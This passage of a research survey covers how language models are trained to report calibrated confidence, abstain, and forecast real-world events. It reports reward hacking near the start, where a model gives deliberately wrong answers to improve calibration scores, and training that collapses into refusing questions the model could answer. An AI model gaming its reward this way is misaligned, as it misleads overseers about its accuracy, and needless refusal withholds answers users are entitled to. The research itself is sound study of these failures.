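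Calibration measures can even make a hacked model look better. With the doubled Brier term, Gemma had a Brier score of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.21 and 0.73 under RLCR. It got these better scores by replacing uncertain answers with ones sure to be wrong, and its accuracy was 30%, compared with 42% under RLCR. The average RLCR reward, which equals accuracy minus the Brier score, shows the problem, since it was 0.17 for the hacked model and 0.21 for the other. Accuracy on hard questions shows it more clearly, because overall accuracy can rise during training as the model improves on easier questions, even while it gives up on the hard ones.

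### Rewards biased towards over- or underconfidence

RLCR penalises overstatement and understatement equally. Tan and colleagues also tested non-hackable rewards that penalise them unequally. One, which they call the "Brier-log hybrid", comes from earlier work by Sean Wu and colleagues. It gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, so it penalises confident errors very heavily. Honest confidence is still the best report under every reward in this family. The unequal penalties affect models that miss the best report, as all models do to some extent.

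The table shows each reward's penalty for reporting a 70% belief 20 points too high or too low, and Gemma's results after training on HotpotQA with paragraphs removed.

| Reward | Cost of stating 90% | Cost of stating 50% | Gemma's average confidence minus accuracy | Gemma's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 | +59 points | 39.8% |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.004 | 0.006 | +39 points | 43.1% |
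| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 | +9 points | 43.0% |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 | −6 points | 41.9% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 | +2 points | 40.7% |

Across models and question sets, rewards that were more lenient towards overstatement generally produced more confident models, with exceptions such as Gemma's last two rows. The size of the penalties probably matters as much as their direction. Overconfidence-1000 penalizes any misreport so little that it hardly differs from rewarding correctness alone.

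A developer of a medical assistant might choose the hybrid because confident errors are the harmful ones. But although the hybrid is non-hackable, heavy penalties can slow learning. On easy DeepMath problems, Qwen2.5-3B reached 33.1% accuracy when trained with the hybrid, compared with 53.1% when rewarded for correctness alone. Tan and colleagues suggest that because the model starts out overconfident, the penalties favour its less confident outputs, which are also less likely to be right, so it has fewer right answers to learn from.

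Training can also get stuck for reasons that have little to do with incentives. In some runs, including one with RLCR, Qwen2.5-3B's average confidence settled at about 10 out of 100 and stayed there for hundreds of steps while its accuracy improved. In one output, the model wrote that a source directly confirmed its answer, then gave a confidence of 10, apparently using a scale of 0 to 10. Most repeat runs didn't have this problem.

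### Training the confidence separately

Another way to prevent the hack is to apply the confidence reward only to the part of the output that deals with confidence. Rewarding Doubt, a reinforcement learning method that Stangel, Bani-Harouni and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a clipped log score and gives no separate reward for correct answers. If that score were applied to the whole output, a model could earn a high reward by giving an obviously wrong answer, such as "banana", and reporting almost no confidence in it. Damani and colleagues note that the Rewarding Doubt team found they could preserve accuracy by restricting the reward in this way.

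Damani and colleagues tried a Brier version of this idea on their correctness-trained model. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, and ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.08, though RLCR did better at 0.03. The model's confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than RLCR's, with an AUROC of 0.53 against 0.69. The researchers suspect that a model already trained on correctness is a poor starting point, and that learning to answer correctly and to state confidence accurately at the same time may help with both.

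Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, do without reinforcement learning altogether. Their method lets the model answer a question and then looks at the probabilities it assigns to each possible confidence from 0 to 100. If qᵢ is the probability of stating i%, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the training loss is

Σ qᵢ × (y − i/100)²

This loss is the Brier score the model would get on average if it chose its stated confidence at random according to those probabilities. It is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right. Because the loss covers every possible confidence at once, the model learns more from each answer than in reinforcement learning, where it learns only from the confidence it happened to state.

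ConfTuner needs only 2,000 questions with one answer each, and training took four minutes on four graphics processors. On HotpotQA, it reduced ECE from 0.48 to 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.68 to 0.10 for Ministral-8B, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-7B. It also improved average calibration on four other question sets. The trained Llama model's confidence in GPT-4o's answers was better calibrated than GPT-4o's own, with an average ECE of 0.10 across the five sets, compared with 0.16.

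ConfTuner suits a developer who is happy with a model's answers and wants better confidence estimates without using much compute. Its loss applies after the answer is fixed, so it gives the model no incentive to choose a worse answer or find a better one. RLCR trains both the answers and the confidence estimates, but takes much more compute.

### Does calibration cost accuracy?

Damani and colleagues prove that a model maximizes its expected reward under RLCR by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence honestly. At that optimum, calibration doesn't reduce accuracy, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

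Ma and colleagues argue that training a model for accuracy and calibration at the same time creates a "gradient conflict". A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model would improve a goal fastest. They assume that a model's more confident outputs tend to be right more often, so making right outputs more likely also raises its average confidence. If the model is already overconfident, better calibration requires lowering that confidence, so the two gradients point in partly opposite directions.

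The derivation omits that higher accuracy itself improves an overconfident model's calibration. Suppose a model is right half the time, with an average confidence of 95% in its right answers and 85% in its wrong ones. Its overall confidence is 90%, 40 points above its accuracy. If training raises accuracy to 60% by making right outputs more common, overall confidence rises to 91%, but the gap shrinks to 31 points. Under the theorem's assumptions, such a shift cannot raise average confidence by more than it raises accuracy. The theorem therefore shows that training for accuracy raises confidence, but not that it must worsen calibration.

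A combined reward can still weaken the incentive to answer correctly. Under RLCR, a right answer with confidence c scores 2c more than a wrong answer with the same confidence. That difference is 1.8 at 90% confidence but only 0.2 at 10%, while under the correctness-only reward it is always 1. On hard questions, where confidence should be low, RLCR therefore favors correct answers only weakly. Halving the weight of the Brier term would raise the difference at 10% confidence from 0.2 to 0.6, but it would also weaken the incentive for honest confidence.

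Ma and colleagues' own method, DCPO (Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization), avoids this by rewarding the reasoning and answer only for correctness and the stated confidence only for calibration. Both rewards apply in the same training run, unlike in Damani and colleagues' experiment with a finished model. DCPO compares the confidence with both the single answer's result and the share of right answers among all the outputs sampled for that question. That share, say five out of eight, is a steadier measure than a single result, but used alone it would teach the model to give its right and wrong answers to a question the same confidence.

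The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and tested it on five sets of competition mathematics. DCPO matched the accuracy of training on correctness alone and beat RLCR's by 4.3%. It also reduced the original model's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128. This is good evidence that RLCR can reduce accuracy on hard problems and that separate rewards can prevent this. It doesn't show that the gradient conflict is the cause, because a weak reward for right answers at low confidence would produce the same result.

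The other experiments fit that explanation fairly well. In Damani and colleagues' tests on HotpotQA and mathematics, RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, it lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by about two points on easy and hard DeepMath problems. Qwen3-4B lost almost no accuracy on easy HotpotQA questions with paragraphs removed, but lost between two and four points on the medium and hard ones, where it also declined to answer more often. A developer whose model can answer most of the questions it will face can expect RLCR to reduce accuracy only slightly. For harder questions, separate rewards or a smaller Brier weight are worth testing against a model trained on correctness alone.

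## Rewarding "I don't know"

A model trained with RLCR answers every question and gives a probability that each answer is right. Many users would rather have no answer than a doubtful one. A reward for saying "I don't know" can train a model to decline, but the designer then has to choose the minimum confidence at which the model should answer.

### A penalty for each threshold

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) traces confident falsehoods to the stage when a model learns to predict text. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday, so it can only know the date if it has read it. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the paper's theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Later training could teach the model to say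 "I don't know" instead, but developers compare models on benchmarks that rarely reward that answer. Of ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, only one gave it any credit, and that credit was small.

On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. By accuracy, o4-mini ranks first. When the researchers told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, with 21.8% right against o4-mini's 20.2%.

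Kalai and colleagues propose announcing the scoring with the question. The examiner chooses a threshold t, then gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for an error. A model with a chance p of being right can expect this score from answering:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score is positive only when p is above t. With t = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 3 points. At 60% confidence, a model's expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. At 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer.

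The researchers tested how such scoring changes a developer's incentives, using Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. As a simple precaution against guessing, they asked each model every question twice and counted it as abstaining if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this precaution lowered every model's accuracy, with Gemini's falling from 71% to 61%. With an announced penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it raised every model's score, with Gemini's rising from 0.46 to 0.55. Without the precaution, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

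The right threshold depends on the use, because an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a chatbot a question.

### What examiners tried first

Examiners have long deducted marks for wrong answers. On a test with five options per question, deducting a quarter of a mark for each wrong answer makes a blind guess worth nothing on average. A student who can rule out two options has a one in three chance of guessing correctly, and gains 1/3 − 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6 of a mark on average by guessing. A cautious student may leave the question blank anyway. Over thirty such questions, that student would score five marks less on average than one who guessed, so scores depend on willingness to guess as well as knowledge.

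The statistician Bruno de Finetti, in 1965, and Shuford, Albert and Massengill, in 1966, studied tests in which students give a probability for each possible answer. Tan and colleagues point out that the 1966 paper already considered an extra reward for naming the right answer and a log score with a lower limit, both of which AI researchers now use.

Certainty-based marking, which University College London has used with medical students, is simpler. Students choose a certainty level of 1, 2 or 3 for each answer. A right answer earns that many marks, while a wrong one loses 0, 2 or 6. Level 2 is the best choice above 67% confidence and level 3 above 80%. Students have no reason to leave an answer blank, because a wrong answer at level 1 loses no marks.

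### From many thresholds to one scoring rule

This marking scheme adds up three of Kalai and colleagues' bets. Level 1 gains 1 mark if the answer is right and loses nothing if it is wrong, which is the bet for a threshold of 0. Moving from level 1 to level 2 gains 1 more mark if the answer is right and loses 2 if it is wrong, the bet for a threshold of 2/3. Moving from level 2 to level 3 gains 1 more or loses another 4, the bet for a threshold of 0.8.

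We can do the same with every threshold from 0 to 1. Suppose a model states confidence c, and a program gives the user its answer only when c is above the threshold t. The model then takes every bet with a threshold below c and declines the rest. If we give each threshold a weight of 2(1 − t), the weights add up to 1, and the average rewards are:

- right answer: ∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)²
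- wrong answer: −∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) × t/(1 − t) dt = −∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = −c²

These are exactly the RLCR rewards, 1 point for a correct answer minus the Brier score. Training with RLCR therefore prepares a model for users with many different thresholds at once.

Tan and colleagues prove that any continuous, non-negative weighting of thresholds with a finite total up to each c gives a reward under which a model gains nothing by making errors deliberately. Apart from constants, every such reward comes from a weighting of this kind. Choosing a scoring rule therefore means choosing which users matter most. RLCR gives only 1% of the weight to thresholds above 0.9, although errors do the most harm there.

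### Behaviourally calibrated training

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first put a random threshold in each prompt and trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, with the matching penalty for errors on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold, and refused to answer too often even when errors carried no penalty.

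They then had the model state a confidence and used the averaged reward. They also tried a weighting that emphasises thresholds near 0 and 1, which gives a clipped log score. Another method used the critic, a second network that some reinforcement learning algorithms train to predict the reward. When the reward depends only on correctness, the critic's prediction can serve as the confidence. The table shows results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. Calibration error here is a smoothed version of ECE, and a higher AUROC means confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones.

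| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, original | 29.1% | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Trained on correctness only | 36.1% | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Averaged reward (same as RLCR) | 39.5% | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Clipped log version | 36.4% | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Critic's prediction | 38.7% | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5, prompted for a confidence | 68.0% | 0.16 | 0.71 |

Calibration improved greatly without reducing accuracy. The small model's confidence also separated right from wrong answers better than GPT-5's did, but Wu and colleagues had trained the small model to do this on mathematics and had only prompted GPT-5.

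Calibration carried over to other subjects only in part, though Wu and colleagues call it a transferable skill. On SimpleQA, the model trained with the averaged reward had a calibration error of 0.46, down from 0.82 and about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The critic's error was higher, at 0.67. The trained model got only 5.8% of the questions right, and a program that showed the model's answers whenever it claimed at least 50% confidence would have answered at least 40% of the questions wrong.

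### Training that ends in refusal

A developer who knows how much harm errors cause can train a model with a single penalty that matches that harm. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained separate copies of Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles, each with a different fixed penalty for wrong answers. The copy with a penalty of 1 learned to abstain on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones, and its errors fell from 15% to below 2%. With a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles early in training but later recovered. With a penalty of 20, it ended up abstaining on everything.

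Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how a model that knows many of the answers can still end up rarely answering. A model's willingness to answer is partly a general habit. If its average chance of being right on the training questions is below the threshold, the penalties make it less willing to answer any question, including those it could get right. Once it rarely answers, it rarely earns the reward for a right answer, so it has little to learn from. Training usually also penalizes a model for moving away from its original version, but Che and colleagues prove that the pull back from this penalty fades at the same rate as the reward signal.

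The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, mixing easy and hard trivia questions so that answering everything would lose points. On 500 easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model was still right at least 94% of the time. When the researchers removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed and took more than 6,000 steps to recover. The average reward rises from a negative number to zero during the collapse, so a developer who watches only the reward will think training is going well.

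GRPO's division by the spread of rewards can also cancel out the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. If a group of 16 outputs contains 15 refusals and one wrong answer, the wrong answer counts as −3.87 after the division, whether the penalty was 1 or 3. A single right answer among 15 refusals would count as +3.87. The model therefore learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, whatever threshold the developer chose.

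Some developers adjust the reward for refusing during training. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a method for search agents that lowers this reward when the model refuses too often. Che and colleagues prefer to remove refusal from training. The model always answers and reports a confidence, and a program applies the threshold afterwards. They recommend giving correctness slightly more weight than RLCR does, so that a correct answer earns some reward even at a confidence of 0. In their experiments, they read confidence from the model's internal state, so they didn't test confidence stated in words.

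Mohamadi and colleagues, however, found that on competition mathematics, models trained for one penalty scored higher at that kind of penalty than an RLCR-style model with a threshold applied afterwards. The model they used could already solve most of the problems, so a collapse was less likely. Training with a fixed penalty is reasonable in that situation, provided the developer regularly checks whether the model is refusing questions it can answer. Training the model's confidence is safer when the training questions are harder or users want different thresholds.

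### Models that ignore the threshold

Announcing a penalty in the prompt is easy, but it often has little effect on how models answer. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 frontier models questions in mathematics, medicine and science, with penalties of up to 100 points per error. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, while more than 10% of their answers were wrong. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, though not enough. Their questions came from SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts, and a missing fact may be easier for a model to detect than a mistake in its reasoning.

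*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated the effect of the threshold from that of the wording. The table shows how often, on average, 12 versions of small open models abstained on 500 factual questions.

| Prompt | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the threshold | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Also says to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" | 93% | 91% | 92% |

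One extra line raised abstention by about 70 points, while raising the threshold had almost no effect. Someone who tested only the second prompt at t = 0.9 might conclude the models were suitably careful. The models also largely ignored the threshold when Moon told them the probability that their answer was right, so poor self-knowledge can't be the only cause. Larger models may do better. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B did respond to a stated threshold, but gave its own confidence only about two thirds of the weight it should have.

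### Benchmarks and system cards

Some benchmarks now penalise errors. One is AA-Omniscience, run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes it among its measures of factuality. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its confidence is above 50%. When *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the benchmark, only three frontier models scored above 0, the score for refusing every question. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly, a joint record, but it gave a wrong answer to 81% of the others, which works out at a score of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8, although it got only 36% right. A new version in October 2026 dropped questions that had become too easy.

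The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%. It had declined almost every question it couldn't answer correctly, but a model that declined every question would have an even lower rate, 0%.

AI companies have reported errors in different ways. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's tests, for a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. They cite OpenAI's system cards for the error rates of o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and Google's announcement of Gemini 3 for using SimpleQA accuracy as a headline figure. A net score discourages wild guesses, but it still rewards answering whenever a model is more than 50% likely to be right, which is too low a threshold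 for medical advice.

### Errors against the share of questions answered

A model can look accurate by answering only easy questions. Suppose model A answers 30 questions out of 100 and gets 27 right, while model B answers 80 and gets 68 right. A's answers are 90% accurate and B's only 85%. But if 29 of B's 30 most confident answers are right, B is the better model even for a cautious user.

A plot of the errors shows this. The evaluator sorts a model's answers by confidence, keeps the most confident 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and plots the error rate among the answers kept against the share of questions answered. A better model has a lower curve. A model that abstains without stating a confidence gives only one point, but an evaluator can get several by changing the penalty. The table shows these points for Mohamadi and colleagues' models on competition mathematics, with the total score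 per 100 questions in the last two columns.

| Penalty in training | Questions answered | Errors among answers | Score if errors cost 1 | Score if errors cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 11.4% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 94% | 6.7% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 66% | 4.2% | 60 | 35 |

The model trained with a penalty of 10 makes the fewest errors. Per 100 questions, it gives about 9 fewer wrong answers but also about 26 fewer right ones. That tradeoff is worthwhile when the penalty for an error is 10 points, but not when it is 1 point.

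On such a plot, a model that refuses too much has its points far to the left, even when errors carry no penalty. A model that ignores the threshold has all its points in nearly the same place. Moon's models with the "I abstain" line answered 7%, 9% and 8% of the questions at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and got 81–84% of those right each time. Moon also had the models answer every question, asked them separately whether each answer was true, and adjusted the resulting probabilities using questions with known answers. A program that applied the same thresholds to these probabilities answered 46%, 17% and 4% of the questions, with accuracies of 71%, 82% and 89%.

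A developer needs to fit the adjustment on questions like the ones users will ask. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and used it on another with more obscure subjects, the program answered too many questions at a threshold of 0.75 and scored worse than a model that never answers.

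## Training models on real-world events

Forecasting real-world events gives a model practice with questions whose answers nobody could look up at the time. Once the outcomes are known, a developer can score the forecasts without asking people to judge them.

### Dated questions and dated evidence

Most methods follow the same steps:

1. Collect settled questions, whose outcomes are now known.
2. Choose a forecast date for each question, and give the model only evidence from before that date.
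3. Sample several forecasts for the question, each with its own reasoning.
4. Score each forecast against the outcome with a proper scoring rule.
5. Update the model so that forecasts that scored above the group's average become more likely, and the rest less likely.

In their comparison of scoring rules, Turtel and colleagues asked a model whether the Trump administration would announce a suspension or end of its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 1, 2026. The model saw only news from January 15 or earlier and wrote eight forecasts. A separate system, which did not see the forecasts, settled the question from later articles. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) had introduced this setup in *Future-as-Label*, and they point out that the data can be labeled just by waiting for the outcome.

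The second step is the hardest to get right. If the model sees later information, it can earn a high reward by finding the answer there, and training then teaches it to look for leaked answers instead of weighing evidence.

A model may already know the answer to a forecasting question from its training data. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, explain that a model that has already read about an event has no reason to search or reason about it. Developers therefore prefer events from after the model's original training data ended, so older question sets become less useful with each new model. Relying on a short recent period is also risky, since a model that practises economic forecasts only during a boom may do badly in a recession.

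Web search can also leak later information to the model. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) avoided search engines because websites update old articles and search rankings can reflect later events. It used monthly snapshots of news sites and gave the model only articles from at least a month before each question settled. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) gave some models access to past revisions of Wikipedia pages.

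Questions can also give away their own answers, especially when a model writes them from articles that report the outcome. Chandak and colleagues had one model write up to three questions for each of about 248,000 news articles. A second model checked the questions, chose the best one per article and rewrote any wording that gave away the answer. They kept 52,183 of the roughly 745,000 questions, or 7%. When they left this wording in, training made the model worse at forecasting. *Curating the Future*, a later version of the paper, also reports that training on the uncurated questions lowered performance.

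A subtler leak comes from keeping only settled questions. Suppose a developer gathers questions in June and finds "Will the minister resign this year?" among the settled ones. The minister must have resigned, because otherwise the question would still be open. A set full of such questions would teach a model to expect too much change. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) avoided this bias in their test set by using only questions originally scheduled to close before they gathered the data.

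### Why one outcome is a noisy signal

If an event has an 80% chance of happening and a model samples two forecasts, 80% and 70%, the 80% forecast has the better expected Brier score, but only by 0.01. It scores better by 0.05 if the event happens and worse by 0.15 if it doesn't. Training therefore pushes the model in the wrong direction on one question in five, and three times as hard as it pushes in the right direction on the others. It takes about 250 such questions for the expected total lead to reach twice its standard deviation.

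Sampling more forecasts for the same question doesn't remove this noise, because they all share one outcome. Training on the same questions repeatedly is worse. Turtel and colleagues (2025) found that it led to severe overfitting, with the model in effect memorising the outcomes, so they showed it each question only once, in chronological order.

The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) adds that a single reward at the end gives little information about which searches or steps of reasoning helped, and that it may encourage a model to just state how often such events usually happen. In the comparison of scoring rules, a model that always said 27%, the share of training events that happened, would have had a Brier score of about 0.204. The best trained models scored 0.165, so they had learned more than this average rate. But they had become only slightly better at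 telling likely events from unlikely ones, with AUROC rising from 0.725 to between 0.735 and 0.751. Much of the improvement in Brier score came from better calibration.

Chandak and colleagues try to reduce the noise by asking open-ended questions, such as who will become Ukraine's prime minister. Bad reasoning often leads to the right answer by luck on a yes-or-no question, but rarely does when there are dozens of possible names.

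Another option is to train on betting market prices. If the true chance of an event is 80%, a market price of 75% is only 5 points off, while the outcome, counted as 0% or 100%, is at least 20 points off. But over many similar events, luck averages out while a consistent error in market prices remains. Among 64 similar events, the share that happen is typically about 5 points from the true chance, so with more events than that, outcomes become more accurate than prices that are consistently 5 points off. Lee and colleagues therefore favour market prices where similar events are rare and outcomes where they are common. They also note that a model trained only on market prices would struggle to beat the market. One earlier method they describe combines the two by accepting any forecast between the market price and a point 15 percentage points closer to the outcome.

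American football has so many similar game situations that a developer can estimate the chance of winning directly from past results. In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to forecast, at any point in a professional game, the chance that the team with the ball would win. Scoring each forecast against the game's result made calibration worse. They then scored forecasts against how often teams had won from similar situations in the past, and the model became as well calibrated as the betting market. A past win rate is less noisy than a single result. If the true chance of winning is 80%, the standard deviation is 40 percentage points for a single result and 4 for a win rate from 100 independent games.

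However, a simple table of past results matched the trained model's Brier score. The experiment shows that a less noisy target can fix calibration, but not that the language model added any accuracy. The method also needs a long record of similar situations, which wars and elections don't provide. A developer has to decide what counts as similar, which is difficult because narrow groups contain too few games and broad ones mix games with different chances.

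### How GRPO's division undoes a proper score

Noise slows learning but doesn't favour overconfidence on average. As described earlier, standard GRPO does favour it, because it divides rewards by their spread within the group.

Suppose the true chance of an event is 80% and all the sampled forecasts are close to 80%. Raising a forecast by one percentage point increases its Brier reward by about 0.004 if the event happens and lowers it by about 0.016 if it doesn't. The event is four times as likely to happen as not, so the gains and losses cancel out on average and the forecast stays near 80%. But the rewards in the group also vary four times as much when the event doesn't happen, so dividing them by their spread makes the gain and the loss the same size. Because the gain is still four times as likely as the loss, training raises the forecast.

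Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, derive the probability that training favours after the division, for any number of possible outcomes:

target(k) = [q(k) ÷ (σₖ + ε)] ÷ Σⱼ [q(j) ÷ (σⱼ + ε)]

Here q(k) is the chance of outcome k given the model's evidence, σₖ is the standard deviation of the rewards across forecasts when k happens, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The formula applies to large groups. In the example, the two standard deviations are in the ratio 1 to 4, so the target is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 ÷ 4), or about 0.94.

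Once the model's forecasts gather around 94%, the rewards vary 16 times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does, and the target rises to 98.5%. For a yes-or-no event and closely grouped forecasts, the target's odds are the true odds multiplied by the odds of the current forecast. The odds therefore rise from 4:1 to 16:1 and then 64:1, and the forecast keeps climbing towards 100%. If the true chance is below 50%, the forecast falls towards 0 instead. Switching to another smooth, strictly proper scoring rule doesn't help, because the ratio between the rewards' standard deviations for the two outcomes is the same under all such rules.

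In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) had already shown the effect for yes-or-no outcomes, using the log score as the reward. They first simulated 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own randomly chosen chance of a "yes", and trained a minimal model to choose a probability from 1% to 99% for each category. They then trained Qwen3-4B on real laboratory results to predict whether disrupting a particular gene would strongly affect a given cell characteristic.

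They also tested two other algorithms that don't divide by the spread. PPO subtracts a learned prediction of the reward, and RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other outputs in the group. In the table, accuracy is the share of forecasts on the correct side of 50%.

| Algorithm | Simulation: ECE / accuracy | Gene experiments: ECE / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.239 / 75% | 0.292 / 67% |
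| GRPO without the division | 0.002 / 75% | 0.036 / 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 / 75% | 0.040 / 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 / 75% | 0.038 / 67% |

In the simulation, standard GRPO led the model to predict 99% for every category with a true chance above 50%, and 1% for every category with a true chance below 50%. Accuracy was the same under all four algorithms, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

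With three or more outcomes, the division can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between outcomes, depending on the spreads. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the division again made forecasts too extreme. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, with and without the division, and tested it on questions from the betting site Polymarket. With the Brier reward, the model had a Brier score of 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it, on the 0-to-2 scale. With the log reward, the scores were 0.779 and 0.687. The division made no significant difference to how often the outcome the model rated most likely happened.

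The log-reward comparison shows more clearly how the division affected the probabilities. With the Brier reward, the division also led to 121 unusable answers out of 3,188, compared with 3 without it, and these account for about half of the difference in score. With the log reward, there were 10 unusable answers with the division and 13 without it, so nearly all of the difference came from worse probabilities. The untrained model scored 0.731 in the main evaluation, so training with the division seems to have made the model worse overall.

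### Extreme forecasts and gibberish

In 2025, Turtel and colleagues made an early attempt to train a language model on real-world events, and ran into overconfidence and incoherent text. They trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket and, in later runs, added 100,000 automatically generated questions. For each question, they chose a random date while betting was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The reward was the negative Brier score.

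With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were in the top or bottom tenth of the scale, many of them at exactly 0 or 100%. Without the division, only 7.9% were. Extreme forecasts aren't always wrong, since some of these questions had nearly certain answers. But when asked whether Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at an event with President Macron, the model trained with standard GRPO reasoned that this was very unlikely and answered 0.000, which is clearly overconfident.

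Removing the division caused a different problem. Some outputs switched between English and Chinese in mid-sentence, and others broke off into meaningless fragments. The reward depended only on the final probability, so nonsense went unpenalized if a reasonable number followed it. The researchers then deducted reward for stray foreign-language text, gibberish and missing explanations, and cut off very long inputs. With these guardrails on the larger question set, 13.1% of forecasts were in the extreme tenths, and gibberish was rarer but still occurred.

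Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in their football model, where training on the final probability made the written reasoning incoherent. They prevented this either by having the model give a probability without reasoning first, or by applying the update only to the forecast and not to the reasoning tokens. The second method kept the reasoning coherent and consistent with the forecast. But it means the reward can't directly improve the model's reasoning, which matters more for a complicated political question than for a football game with four minutes left.

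The next table shows how the models in the 2025 experiments performed on 1,265 later Polymarket questions. Brier scores are on the 0-to-1 scale. ReMax is another algorithm that subtracts a baseline without dividing by the spread.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
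| OpenAI's o1, not trained on events | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket's prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about two fifths of the gap between the original model and the market. It also helped a small model outperform o1, a leading reasoning model at the time, although combining seven forecasts contributed to the ReMax model's result.

A forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still know something that the price doesn't reflect. The researchers simulated buying one share on every question, choosing the side the model considered underpriced and adding a cent to each price for costs. Trading on the ReMax forecasts would have made $52, and trading on o1's would have made $39. The simulation assumes that anyone could have traded at the quoted price, so the profits are better evidence that the forecasts contained additional information than that trading on them would make money.

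### Letting the model find its own evidence

In those experiments, the researchers chose the evidence. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post by the forecasting developer Mantic, explains that the most successful systems in forecasting tournaments had combined an off-the-shelf model with specialised research. Mantic wanted to know whether a model trained for forecasting would do better than the off-the-shelf one. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this training notably improved results on a benchmark run by Metaculus, but that the model didn't learn to search because the research was done beforehand. FutureWorld and Ye and colleagues' system, AlphaBet, both include search in training.

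| Project | Model size (parameters) | Training questions | Source of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues (2025) | 14 billion | 10,000 from Polymarket, plus 100,000 generated | Headlines chosen in advance |
| OpenForecaster (Chandak and colleagues) | 8 billion | 52,183 open-ended questions | Articles chosen in advance |
| Mantic (Thinking Machines) | 120 billion | About 10,000 yes-or-no questions | Research done in advance |
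| FutureWorld (Han and colleagues) | 3 to 8 billion | Up to 500 a day for eight days | The model's own web searches |
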